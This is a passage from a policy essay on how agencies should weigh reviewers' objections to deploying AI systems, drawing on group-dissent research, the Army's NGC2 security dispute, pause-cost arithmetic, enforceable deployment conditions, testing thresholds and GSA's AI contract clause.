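Asking how each side had reached its number was more useful. The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting the public during launches, had studied nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was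 close to 1 or ought to be.

### What dissent does to a group

The updating rule describes an official who hears an objection and adjusts a risk estimate. But officials often decide in meetings, where an objection can also change what everyone else says.

Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the group has enough information to find the best option but no single member does. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 15 of 18 groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read about only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Together they still had every fact, and the researchers had warned them that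 their colleagues might know things they didn't. Only 7 of these 38 groups chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

Group members tended to discuss what they all already knew and what supported their existing preference. *Quality of group decisions by board members* describes a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, which also found that groups often fail to share what only one member knows. Knowledge is divided in much the same way at an agency's approval meeting. Everyone has read the vendor's briefing, but perhaps only the tester knows that the system failed on poor connections, and only the privacy officer knows where the data goes.

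In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether a dissenter would help groups choose an airline pilot from four candidates. They first asked participants for their preferences, then used those preferences to form 135 groups of three.

When all three members began by preferring the same wrong candidate, 2 out of 28 groups (7%) found the right one. When members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 out of 46 groups (26%) found the right one. When one dissenter favoured the right candidate, 26 out of 42 groups (62%) succeeded, as did all 19 groups with full information. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups without dissent.

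A mistaken objection can therefore still improve a decision, because it prompts other people to share what they know. This is the weakest result of the set, since it barely reached statistical significance and the assignment to groups was not fully random. The students also had no boss in the room and no career at stake. Still, it gives officials a reason to continue a meeting after an objection that looks weak, and to ask each specialist for facts before announcing their own preference.

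Some organisations try to get the same benefit by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the proposal. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that this works, and described two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people used computers to discuss compensation for an injury in what they believed were groups of four, but the researchers had scripted the other members' messages. One of these members argued for a much higher payment, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had assigned the role, using the same arguments in both cases. People who faced the sincere dissenter then thought about both sides, while people who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

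In the second experiment of *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted the solutions people proposed to a management problem. Sincere dissent increased the number, but a devil's advocate did not, even when the others knew the advocate believed the assigned position.

Other researchers have had better results with assigned critics. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocacy improves group decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because Nemeth compared assigned critics with sincere ones and measured thoughts and ideas, while the more favourable studies compared assigned critics with ordinary discussion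 and measured whether the group chose well. An assigned critic is probably better than none, but worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees.

The official should also weigh objections from devil's advocates and sincere reviewers differently. A devil's advocate objects to every system, sound or defective, so the objection itself has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the evidence the advocate finds should change the estimate. When a sincere reviewer who usually approves systems objects to one, the objection itself is evidence of risk, even before the official considers the reasons for it.

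### Practical tests of weight

An official without figures on a reviewer's habits can still ask what would make the likelihood ratio large or small. Five tests cover most of these factors.

The first test is whether someone else can reproduce the evidence. In the hypothetical asylum case, the language specialist found that the translation tool reversed the meaning of 11 out of 200 answers. If a defective tool reverses 5% of answers and an acceptable one reverses 0.5%, that result is about 16 million times as likely with the defective tool. With evidence this strong, it hardly matters who the specialist is or whether the prior was 2% or 30%. There is still doubt about whether the specialist marked the answers correctly, which another Dari speaker can settle in a day, and about whether the recordings were typical. An objection that nobody can check rests on the reviewer's judgement, so the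 other tests matter much more.

Reviewers with expertise in the kind of fault in question are better at distinguishing defective systems from sound ones, so their objections should change the estimate more. A security engineer's view deserves great weight on access controls but less on whether an interview tool is fair to traumatised people. Seniority is a poor substitute for relevant expertise, because the person who has used the system most is often junior.

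To judge independence, the official should ask whether the reviewers had read each other's memos and whether they used the same data. Two reviewers who ran the same flawed test have in effect made one objection. Reviewers should write down their conclusions before they compare notes, which takes little effort. Reassurances need the same scrutiny, since five managers who rely on one vendor briefing are in effect one source. But an official shouldn't refuse to act until a second person comes forward. Among the Bangladeshi teams in which at least one worker reported physical harassment, only 14% had two or more who did, so a rule requiring two complainants would have missed about six in seven of those teams. A rare software fault may also have only one witness.

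A reviewer's track record would be the most direct guide, if agencies kept it. The Food and Drug Administration comes closest, because it publishes internal disagreements about the drugs it approves. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, found recorded disagreement in 42 of the 174 approval packages for new drugs from 2011 to 2015. In 12 of them, staff or leaders had disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all, and 11 of those 12 drugs reached the market with extra conditions, such as further studies. But MacGregor and colleagues did not check whether the dissenters' concerns proved correct, and their sample excluded drugs that the agency rejected, so even this record can't supply a likelihood ratio.

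An agency that wants a record of how accurate its reviewers are should log each reviewer's approvals as well as objections, then note a year later which systems turned out to have serious faults. It should score an objection by whether the fault was there when the reviewer objected, because if engineers then repair the fault, the objection may look like a false alarm. If the agency cancels the purchase, nobody will find out whether the objection was right.

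Finally, the evidence has to apply to the planned use and the current version of the system, and vendors' evidence often does not. For example, a high score on a public benchmark does little to answer an objection from a reviewer who tried the system on the agency's own files.

### Biases on both sides

A reviewer who gets blamed for failures but not for delay might object to 90% of defective systems and 60% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so an objection raises a 10% chance of a defect to about 14%, and officials are right to discount it. Approval from this reviewer lowers the same 10% chance to under 3%, which makes it stronger evidence than approval from a reviewer who objects less readily.

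Objectors see the new system's faults up close and may forget how often the existing process goes wrong. Someone who has put an objection in writing may also find it hard to withdraw it after the fault is fixed. An official can guard against this reluctance by holding the objector to the result they said in advance would satisfy them.

The people who want to go ahead have biases too, and usually more power to act on them. They have announced dates and spent money, and they may relax a standard step by step, with a plausible reason each time. Feynman described this happening with the turbine blades in the space shuttle's engines. Under the original rule, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA later set the limit for the blades at the running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. It defended the change by counting a blade as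 failed only when it broke, and by that definition no engine had failed. An official should be suspicious if the definition of failure changes after an objection arrives.

Deadlines add to the pressure. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, describes work by Carpenter and colleagues, who found that approvals bunched up just before the review deadlines that a 1992 law gave the agency. Drugs approved then had more safety problems once they reached the market. The deadlines may not have caused all of those problems, since reviewers probably take longest over drugs that were doubtful to begin with. Even so, an official who signs on the last permitted day should ask whether the objection looks weaker than it did a month earlier and, if so, what new evidence explains the change.

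## Choosing between deploying, testing, limiting and stopping

After deciding how credible an objection is, an official can do more than approve or refuse the system. There are seven common responses, and an agency can combine several. The examples in the table use the hypothetical translation tool for asylum interviews.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the objection, with reasons | Evidence shows that the fault is absent, trivial or irrelevant to this use | The agency will use a newer version, which passed the specialist's own test |
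| Fix the fault | Engineers know the cause, and someone can repeat the test afterwards | The vendor repairs the handling of "not", and a Dari speaker checks 600 fresh answers |
| Test further | The facts are uncertain, and some possible result would change the decision | The agency records interviews at three more offices |
| Restrict users or data | The danger comes from particular users, data or tasks | Staff use the tool only for office notices |
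| Run a pilot | The fault would show up only in real use, and the agency can catch and reverse any harm | One office tries the tool with an interpreter listening |
| Delay | Something specific will change by a known date | The agency waits for a version due in May |
| Cancel | No likely repair would make the use lawful or safe enough, or another option is better | The agency hires interpreters |

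An official who rejects an objection has to answer the claim the objector actually made. If the objector still disagrees, going ahead counts as overriding the objection.

Before ordering a test, the official should write down which result would stop the launch. If no result would, the test only adds delay. An open-ended delay also lets the agency avoid a decision. Once staff move to other projects and the vendor's offer expires, the agency has in effect cancelled the system without anyone having to defend the choice.

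Restrictions are often easy to impose, but they only work if the system can enforce them. The early version of the Army's NGC2 could not separate users by clearance, so it could not have enforced a rule that only cleared staff may open certain files. To protect those files, the Army would have had to keep them off the platform.

Pilots can reveal faults that develop in daily use, such as officers no longer checking translations after a few weeks without apparent problems, but they are a poor way to find rare faults. A pilot of 100 interviews has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one interview in 1,000. A pilot also exposes real people to the risk, and its small size doesn't reduce the harm to an applicant whose claim fails because of a mistranslation.

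### When a pause for testing is worth its cost

The hardest choice is often whether to delay a system for more testing. A simple rule helps when the official can roughly estimate the loss. Let p be the chance of a serious defect, d the share of such defects that the test would catch in time to fix, L the loss a defect would cause, and C the cost of the delay.

If the agency goes ahead at once, its expected loss is p × L. If it pauses, it pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L from the defects that the test misses. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

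p × d × L > C

Suppose that a pause costs $17 million and that the test would catch 90% of serious defects in time. The U.S. Army announced that its first NGC2 contract with Anduril's team was worth $99.6 million over 11 months, so $17 million is a little under two months of spending at that rate. The chances of a defect used below come from the earlier example of a reviewer's objection.

| Situation | Chance of a serious defect | Loss above which a pause pays |
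|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 10% | $189 million |
| After one objection | 31% | $61 million |
| After a second, independent objection | 64% | $30 million |

If a serious defect would cost $100 million and the chance of one is 10%, the test would save only $9 million on average, so the official should go ahead without a pause. If the objection raises that chance to 31%, the test would save about $28 million, and the official should pause even though the objection is still probably wrong.

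The quality of the test matters as much as the strength of the objection. A code scan, for example, does little to address a tester's concern that the radios will lose their connection. If the planned test would catch only 30% of the relevant defects, and the chance of such a defect is 31%, pausing to test pays only when the loss would exceed about $183 million.

The same arithmetic helps an official decide when to stop testing. A clean result from the 90% test lowers the chance of a defect from 31% to about 4%. Assuming a second test would catch 90% of whatever the first one missed, another pause at the same price would be worth it only if the loss were above roughly $440 million. So an official can consistently accept a reviewer's request for one test and refuse a second.

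These results hold only if L is the average loss from leaving the defect in the system, allowing for the chance that it never causes trouble or that users notice it early. C has to include what people lose by waiting as well as the bills for staff and contractors. The results also assume that a sound system never fails the test. If one might, C should also include the expected cost of needless repairs.

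The rule also assumes that a repair costs the same before launch as after, which probably undervalues testing. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, urges testers to find cyber vulnerabilities early, when they are "significantly cheaper and easier to mitigate". Finally, the rule compares a pause only with full deployment. If the agency can restrict the system to harmless work while the test runs, that may be better than either option.

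### Where the rule fails

On expected losses alone, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. An official can reasonably consider the 1% chance worse if the larger loss includes deaths or exposed secrets. An agency can end a pause and deploy the system later, but it can't undo those harms, so the official should be willing to pause for a smaller expected loss than this comparison alone would justify. Waiting can also do permanent harm. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had delayed its suicide-risk model for six months of tests, clinicians might have missed veterans they could have called in time.

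The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. When ICE scans faces in the street, the agency benefits while a misidentified passer-by is harmed. The total may favour deployment even though the passer-by gains nothing, and an agency that counts only its own losses will leave the passer-by's loss out of L. An official should estimate losses to people outside the agency separately and ask what the agency could offer them, such as quick correction of a mistake.

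If the law forbids a use of AI, that use remains illegal whatever its benefits or savings. When staff disagree about what the law allows, the official needs an answer from lawyers or a court, because more testing of the software won't settle the question.

When nobody can estimate the loss, the official can work backwards from the break-even figure. For example, nobody can put a price on an enemy's hidden access to a division's battle plans, but an official facing a 31% chance of it only has to decide whether it would cost more than $61 million. This method relies on knowing the cost of the pause, so it helps much less when commanders believe that waiting would lose them a military advantage but can't say how large the advantage is.

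### The Army's response to the NGC2 memo

Chiulli's memo of 5 September 2025 found that the NGC2 prototype lacked access limits and activity logs and ran outside applications that had not been assessed. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*, reported that one application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that the Army still had to assess, though some would probably have proved harmless.

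The faults made one another worse. An intruder who got in through a weak application could have reached everything else without leaving a trace. Chiulli gave the "very high risk" rating because of this danger of "persistent undetectable access."

The Army, however, considered the same prototype a low technical risk because it saw Anduril's work as a larger version of something the company had already done, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). That rating was about whether Anduril could build the system, while Chiulli was concerned with whether an enemy could get into it.

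Anduril dismissed the memo as out of date. Its partner Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform, but that claim, even if true, did not address the problem of the other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, gave the most useful reply. He told Reuters on 3 October that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that, as far as he knew, only one application still had vulnerabilities.

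Army officials also said the fixes had let a planned exercise, Ivy Sting, take place "without delay" on 15 September, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site. That was ten days after the memo. In a press briefing transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), Major General Patrick Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division described the first Ivy Sting as one observer sending a mission to one gun.

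The Army's choice to run such a small exercise while engineers worked on the faults was defensible, as long as it kept sensitive data off the platform. But ten days is a short time to build and test access controls and logging, and it is unclear from public accounts which repairs the engineers had finished by then.

The Army also changed how it approves software. Joseph Welch, who led the NGC2 effort, said that by November the Army could bring a new product into its accredited environment in days, a process that had normally taken up to nearly a year. The share of applications the Army turns away would help show whether its checks had become more efficient or less thorough. Officials told Axios that security requirements had kept some vendors out, but Axios reported no figure.

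Ellis argued that if the Army had built the whole platform and then taken it apart for security scans, "It would take forever." This is a good reason to scan each application as it arrives, but it doesn't justify letting applications in before anyone has scanned them, which was Chiulli's complaint.

The Army has held many exercises since the memo, but little of the evidence from them concerns security. The Army Test and Evaluation Command evaluated an exercise from January and February 2026. According to GAO, the command saw progress in every layer of the system and judged the communications links resilient, although the exercise had not stressed them "to the fullest capacity". The command deferred a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later events.

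A tougher test was due in May, during an exercise called Ivy Mass. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian had promised the previous November that a full red team, a group that plays the enemy, would attack the division's networks and that "a full readout" would follow. DVIDS, the military's media service, confirmed that the division fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks, but no results from those attacks appear to be public.

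The Pentagon's independent testing office has not published a verdict on NGC2 either. Its March 2026 report does not list NGC2 among the Army programmes, but the omission means little because the report covers a year that ended less than four weeks after Chiulli signed the memo.

DOT&E has shown that it can publish a conclusion about security without helping an attacker. Its *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)*, an entry on the Army's existing command-post software, leaves out the classified details but states that the software can survive cyberattack when trained defenders protect it with the right tools. Congress and the public would learn more from one such sentence about NGC2 than they have from the Army's assurances.

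In July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers took part in a ten-day exercise with NGC2 in the Mojave Desert. More than 100 assessors recorded the results, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026). The simulation team hoped to model non-kinetic effects, such as jamming, more fully in the next experiment. In DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), soldiers said that, besides the connection problems, hardware overheated and some applications did not show all the data they needed.

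On 29 July, the day the exercise ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale. Few of the assessors' findings can have been fully analysed by then. The Army could still drop parts of the system after the decision. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, said it would "walk away from" anything that did not perform as advertised.

The Army has since committed much more money, including a contract worth up to $1.8 billion that it awarded Anduril in October to continue work on the shared data layer (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). It wants all of I Corps, which oversees troops in the Indo-Pacific, to have the system by the end of fiscal 2027 if the funds arrive. Nine companies also won $93.6 million in contracts to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).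 With more outside software coming to the platform, the Army's checks on that software matter more than they did in 2025.

The rule for pausing can be used to estimate roughly what a good security test would be worth at this stage. Army officials told GAO that equipping the 4th Infantry Division costs over $1 billion. If the fixes have cut the chance of a serious security defect to 10%, and such a defect would cost at most $1 billion, a test that caught 90% of these defects in time would be worth up to $90 million, more than five times the cost of the pause in the example. The $1 billion limit is probably too low for a network that soldiers rely on in battle. The Army should therefore finish an independent security test before I Corps depends on the system. It may already have done so at Ivy Mass, but outsiders can't check.

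### Who should have the last word

Some people would let any serious objection block a system until someone answers it. A block gives the project's managers a reason to answer quickly. Without one, reviewers have to persuade an official who is usually under pressure to launch and can wait for them to give up. Security authorizing officials like Chiulli can already refuse approval, which may be one reason the Army dealt with the memo within weeks.

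The cost of a general block depends on how many objections are false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier example objected to 195 of 1,000 systems and was right about 60 of them. Pausing all 195 at $17 million each would cost about $3.3 billion and catch 54 defects in time, or roughly $61 million per defect. That is well worth paying for a battlefield network, but far too much for a tool that tidies meeting notes.

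The meaning of "answers" matters too. If the official has to satisfy the objector, every reviewer has a veto, and managers will try to appoint reviewers who never use it. If the official only has to reply in writing to each claim, the block may last only a week. A block that short is worth having for systems that could do serious harm, because it makes the official confront the objection and causes little delay if the objection is wrong.

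Others would leave the decision to the official responsible for the mission, because delay also risks lives or military advantage. When the U.S. Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk to national security "is not moving too fast. It's not moving fast enough" (*Army leaders*, 2026). The Pentagon took the same view in its January 2026 AI strategy.

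Driscoll may be right about the Army as a whole, but the claim needs evidence in each case. An official who argues that a delay would do harm should be able to say how long it would last, what soldiers would use in the meantime and how likely they are to need the new system before the delay ends. The Army itself says that fixing NGC2 before the first exercise caused no delay. A month's pause during peacetime training in Colorado also does far less harm than one during a war, when soldiers could die because they have to use a slower system.

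Some risks should be left to the mission's commander. Ellis told reporters that commanders should decide how much electromagnetic signal their units give off, since a unit that transmits more may be easier to target. The commander knows about that danger and can change the setting from day to day. But a commander can't adjust to an intruder nobody can detect, and on a shared network, a risk one unit accepts may expose the others. An official responsible for a single mission should not be able to accept that risk alone.

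Another argument, based on democracy, is that elected governments may overrule experts if they do so openly. How much danger soldiers or citizens should face is partly a question of values, on which a security engineer has no special authority, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly. This is persuasive about values, but a president who accepts a 31% chance of a defect doesn't make the defect any less likely. Elected leaders also have to obey the law until the legislature changes it, and voters may not punish them for harming people who can't vote, such as asylum seekers.

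The Army's handling of NGC2 did not meet the condition of openness. The public learned of the memo because the news site Breaking Defense obtained a copy, as Pomerleau reported. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief and an appointed official, said in a July 2026 announcement that NGC2 met the need to act with "speed and acceptable risk", but the announcement contains no explanation of what the remaining risk was or why it was acceptable.

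Congress did put pressure on the Army. The final defence policy bill for fiscal 2026 held back half of the programme's money until the Army supplied more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. Garbarino's House text for such a limit, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, begins with a request for detailed funding plans. In August 2026 GAO found that the Army still had no cost estimate for the life of the whole effort and no detailed schedule beyond fiscal 2027.

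Legislators can't judge whether a government was right to overrule its experts if they never hear what the experts said. If a system is secret, the government should at least give the committees that fund the programme the objection and its reasons for going ahead.

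## Setting conditions and reopening the decision after deployment

An official who thinks an objection is partly right can approve the system with conditions. This often disrupts work less than a pause, because staff can use the system while the agency gathers evidence. But if nobody can tell when the agency has broken a condition, or nobody has the power to act on a breach, the official has in practice overridden the objection.

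### Writing an enforceable condition

Suppose the vendor in the asylum example releases version 4.2 of its translation tool, and it reverses none of the specialist's 600 fresh answers. The specialist is still uneasy, because the recordings again came from one office. The project manager offers a compromise: "Officers will use the tool with appropriate human oversight, and we will monitor its accuracy." Nobody could ever show that the agency had broken this condition. An enforceable one might read:

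> Officers in two offices may use version 4.2 to translate Dari in first asylum interviews until 30 September. They may not hold an inconsistency against an applicant until an interpreter has checked the recording. Each month the language unit will check 600 randomly chosen answers from both offices. If it finds two or more reversed meanings, or if the vendor changes the model, the head of the unit will switch the tool off the same day and the offices will use telephone interpreters. Only the official who accepted the risk may switch it back on, after a new test and with written reasons.

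The rule about inconsistencies protects applicants most, and it costs much less than an interpreter in every interview.

The head of the language unit is a good choice to control the switch because nobody judges the unit on how soon the tool launches. That person needs a deputy to cover holidays and the technical means to lock the tool without asking the project manager. Switching the tool off is deliberately easier than switching it back on because a few unnecessary days with interpreters do less harm than a wrongly refused claim.

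With the expiry date, the people who want to keep using the tool have to justify it, whereas without one a critic would have to collect enough evidence to end its use. US civilian agencies have to renew their waivers every year for the same reason. The fallback also needs its own budget. If the agency lets its contract for telephone interpreters lapse, the head of the unit can suspend the tool only by cancelling interviews, and will hesitate to do so.

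US civilian agencies must already pause or stop any high-impact AI use that does not meet the required safeguards, according to National Law Review's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2025). But a translation tool can have all the required paperwork and still mistranslate, so each use also needs its own failure threshold for pausing or stopping it.

Conditions also need staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges on a well-defended network that the agency monitored continuously. Those limits reasonably answer a security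 objection, but monitoring a network won't reveal that an answer is missing the word "not". At the specialist's pace of 200 answers a day, the monthly check takes a Dari speaker three days. A second AI model could do a first pass, but the agency would have to test it too. If nobody can spare three days a month for the check, the official should know that before signing.

### How much testing a threshold needs

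If a system fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The result is called a 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were higher, this many trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 support one below 0.1%. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 trials.

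The official should work out how many people the error rate would affect. The highest rate consistent with the specialist's clean test is about one reversed answer in 200. At that rate, about 39% of interviews with 100 answers would contain at least one reversal. The condition therefore still requires an interpreter when an inconsistency could count against someone.

A system that passes every test can still fail many times when it is used at large scale. Even if ICE's face-recognition app had passed 3,000 trials without an error before launch, that record would have been compatible with up to 100 wrong results in its first 100,000 uses. Supporting an error rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free trials, more than most agencies could check by hand. Where one failure does grave harm, an agency usually has to limit the consequences of a failure because it can't show that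 failures are rare enough.

A suspension threshold involves a trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. The figures below are for the monthly check of 600 answers.

| The agency suspends the tool after | Chance of suspending a tool that reverses 1 answer in 200 | Chance of suspending a tool that reverses 1 answer in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reversal | 95% | 26% |
| Two reversals | 80% | 4% |

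Two reversals looks like the better trigger if the agency can accept the lower rate. Even then, the better tool would have about a 36% chance of being suspended needlessly at least once in a year of monthly checks. That risk is tolerable only because the interpreters are ready to take over.

### Trials that don't support the inference

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that nobody is trying to make the system fail.

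Suppose the tool struggles with certain accents, getting everything right for some speakers and failing badly for others. Then 300 answers from ten applicants are closer to ten trials than to 300, and even if the tool gets them all right, it could still fail about a quarter of all speakers. Retesting until the result is clean is also misleading. A tool with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but if the vendor can repeat the test ten times with fresh answers and report the best result, the chance of reporting a clean one rises to about 40%.

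Even a large number of trials can be worthless if they differ from real use. Three thousand clear recordings of people reading prepared answers are little evidence of how well a system will handle a frightened applicant on a bad phone line. In the procurement memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) told agencies to run their independent evaluations on data that the vendor can't see and that is as similar as possible to the data in actual use.

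The rule fails more completely against an adversary, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. They look for an input that works, then use it again. Even an attacker who guesses blindly benefits from repetition. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, a program that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A count of clean trials therefore can't resolve an objection like Chiulli's to NGC2, and the official should ask who attacked the system, for how long and with what access.

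### When the model changes

Vendors replace models faster than agencies usually revisit decisions. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). The retirement date was 14 months after the date in the model's full name. A three-year approval could outlast two such models, and the Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release would make turnover even faster.

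A new version of a system can make an earlier objection out of date, as Anduril argued about the NGC2 memo, and it can do the same to a clean test result. Agencies should therefore rerun the objector's test on the new version, and treat the earlier results, good or bad, as only a starting guess until they do. They will be tempted to drop the old objection but keep the old approval, which would be inconsistent.

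An agency should reopen the decision when a change can affect the system's output, even if the model's name stays the same. Such changes include new standing instructions, weaker safety filters, a different collection of documents for the system to search, and permission to operate other software. The agency should also reopen it if the system gets new users, data or purposes, if it loses a safeguard such as the interpreters' contract, or if there is a single serious incident of the kind the objector described. It should not reopen the decision for a new menu layout unless the layout changes what staff see before they decide.

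The agency can reopen the decision without starting again. It can run its old test answers through both versions of the translation system, ask a Dari speaker to read only the translations that differ, and then add a fresh sample. If the differences are few and harmless, the official can renew the approval in days.

### Contract terms

An agency can do little of this without the vendor's cooperation, so the conditions have to be in the contract. Vought's M-25-22 applies to civilian contracts whose solicitations were issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. The General Services Administration (GSA) later added a standard clause on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, reports that GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026 and that it took effect on 19 October.

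The main accounts of the clause are by Zava, Will (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026) and the law firm Wiley (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

| What the agency needs | M-25-22 | GSA's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Vendors must give agencies the access and time to test, unless the agency lets the vendor test under close watch | The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its users have it |
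| Notice of model changes | Agencies should consider requiring notice before new features arrive | Notice within 7 days of identifying a harmful change, and reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days (15 for minor versions) |
| Incident reports | No specific requirement | Notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause |
| Data rights | No training of commercial models on non-public agency data without consent | Deletion of government data and custom models at the end, with a written record |
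| A way to stop | Criteria for ending the use, where practicable | Suspension at any time; after termination for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order |

Each text covers some products that the other leaves out. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, while GSA's clause expressly covers document and productivity tools where the language model is a material feature. But GSA's clause would not cover a face-recognition app, so an agency buying one would need terms based on M-25-22. GSA wrote its clause for its own contracts, so an agency that buys elsewhere has to negotiate similar terms itself. The contracting officer decides whether to add the clause to contracts GSA had already signed.

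Vought's memorandum requires the right to test, but it only encourages agencies to demand that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the vendor roll back one that fails. An agency should make both demands mandatory for a system with an unresolved objection. The memorandum also forbids contracts from stopping an agency from sharing a vendor's test methods and results internally, so a tester can show them to a worried privacy officer.

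GSA's seven-day notice is weaker than it looks because the period starts when the contractor identifies the harm. Officers may already have been using the worse version for weeks, and a vendor that never looks for harm may never have to report it. The side-by-side period is more useful, though Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. It is also short, since one Dari speaker would need 15 working days to check 3,000 answers, which fits within 30 calendar days but not 15. A contractor that resells another company's model only has to pass on a retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available.

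A mistranslation that harms an applicant would not necessarily violate the clause, so the agency should write its own definition of a reportable incident. It could require the vendor to report any confirmed reversal of meaning within 72 hours, including those that other customers find. For systems that act in several steps, investigators get a summary of the recorded actions and retrieved sources under the clause. They should treat this summary as a log, since the clause states that it is "not a faithful explanation of the model’s internal reasoning".

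If an agency ends a contract because of a disputed fault, the deletion rule could destroy the version, settings and records needed to tell whether the objector was right. The clause lets the agency prevent this by giving a written instruction, which it should do before the contract closes.

### Objections to GSA's clause

GSA published two drafts before the final text, and companies criticized both. After the June draft, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked for a phased timetable. It also called the duties that the clause would pass down to developers of open-weight models "unworkable". Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models, and their developers may have no dealings with the agency. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

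GSA gave way on part of this, and the final duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. The concession probably reduces safety only slightly, because a downloaded model stays the same until someone replaces it. The prime contractor also remains responsible for carrying out the clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of the final text could discourage technology companies from selling to the government, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

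Civil-liberties groups worried instead about the clause's rules on bias. Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a 2025 executive order. GSA has since removed most of that language. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it showed how unworkable the requirement was. But the government can still assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that nobody knows what that phrase covers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final clause strikes a better balance but still leaves officials some room to coerce vendors.

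That matters for safety conditions because the same clause lets the government suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor satisfactorily dealt with the performance problem. With the broader power, an official could act on a serious warning the same day, but could also punish a vendor because the administration dislikes its model's answers. An agency can reduce that risk by requiring whoever suspends a model to record which condition it broke and the evidence for the breach.

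## Escalating a disagreement that is not settled

An objector may read the official's answer and still believe the system is dangerous. If the two understand each other, another exchange of memos won't help, and someone else has to decide. The agency needs rules for who decides, how long they have and whether work continues in the meantime. Four US agencies have written such rules for disputes about nuclear reactors, spacecraft, medical devices and foreign policy. NASA strengthened its rules after engineers' concerns about the space shuttle Columbia did not reach the people who could have acted on them.

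### The lost warnings about Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and a little over 80 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who had studied film of the launch wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which the Defense Department might have been able to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three requests for images, none of which succeeded. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

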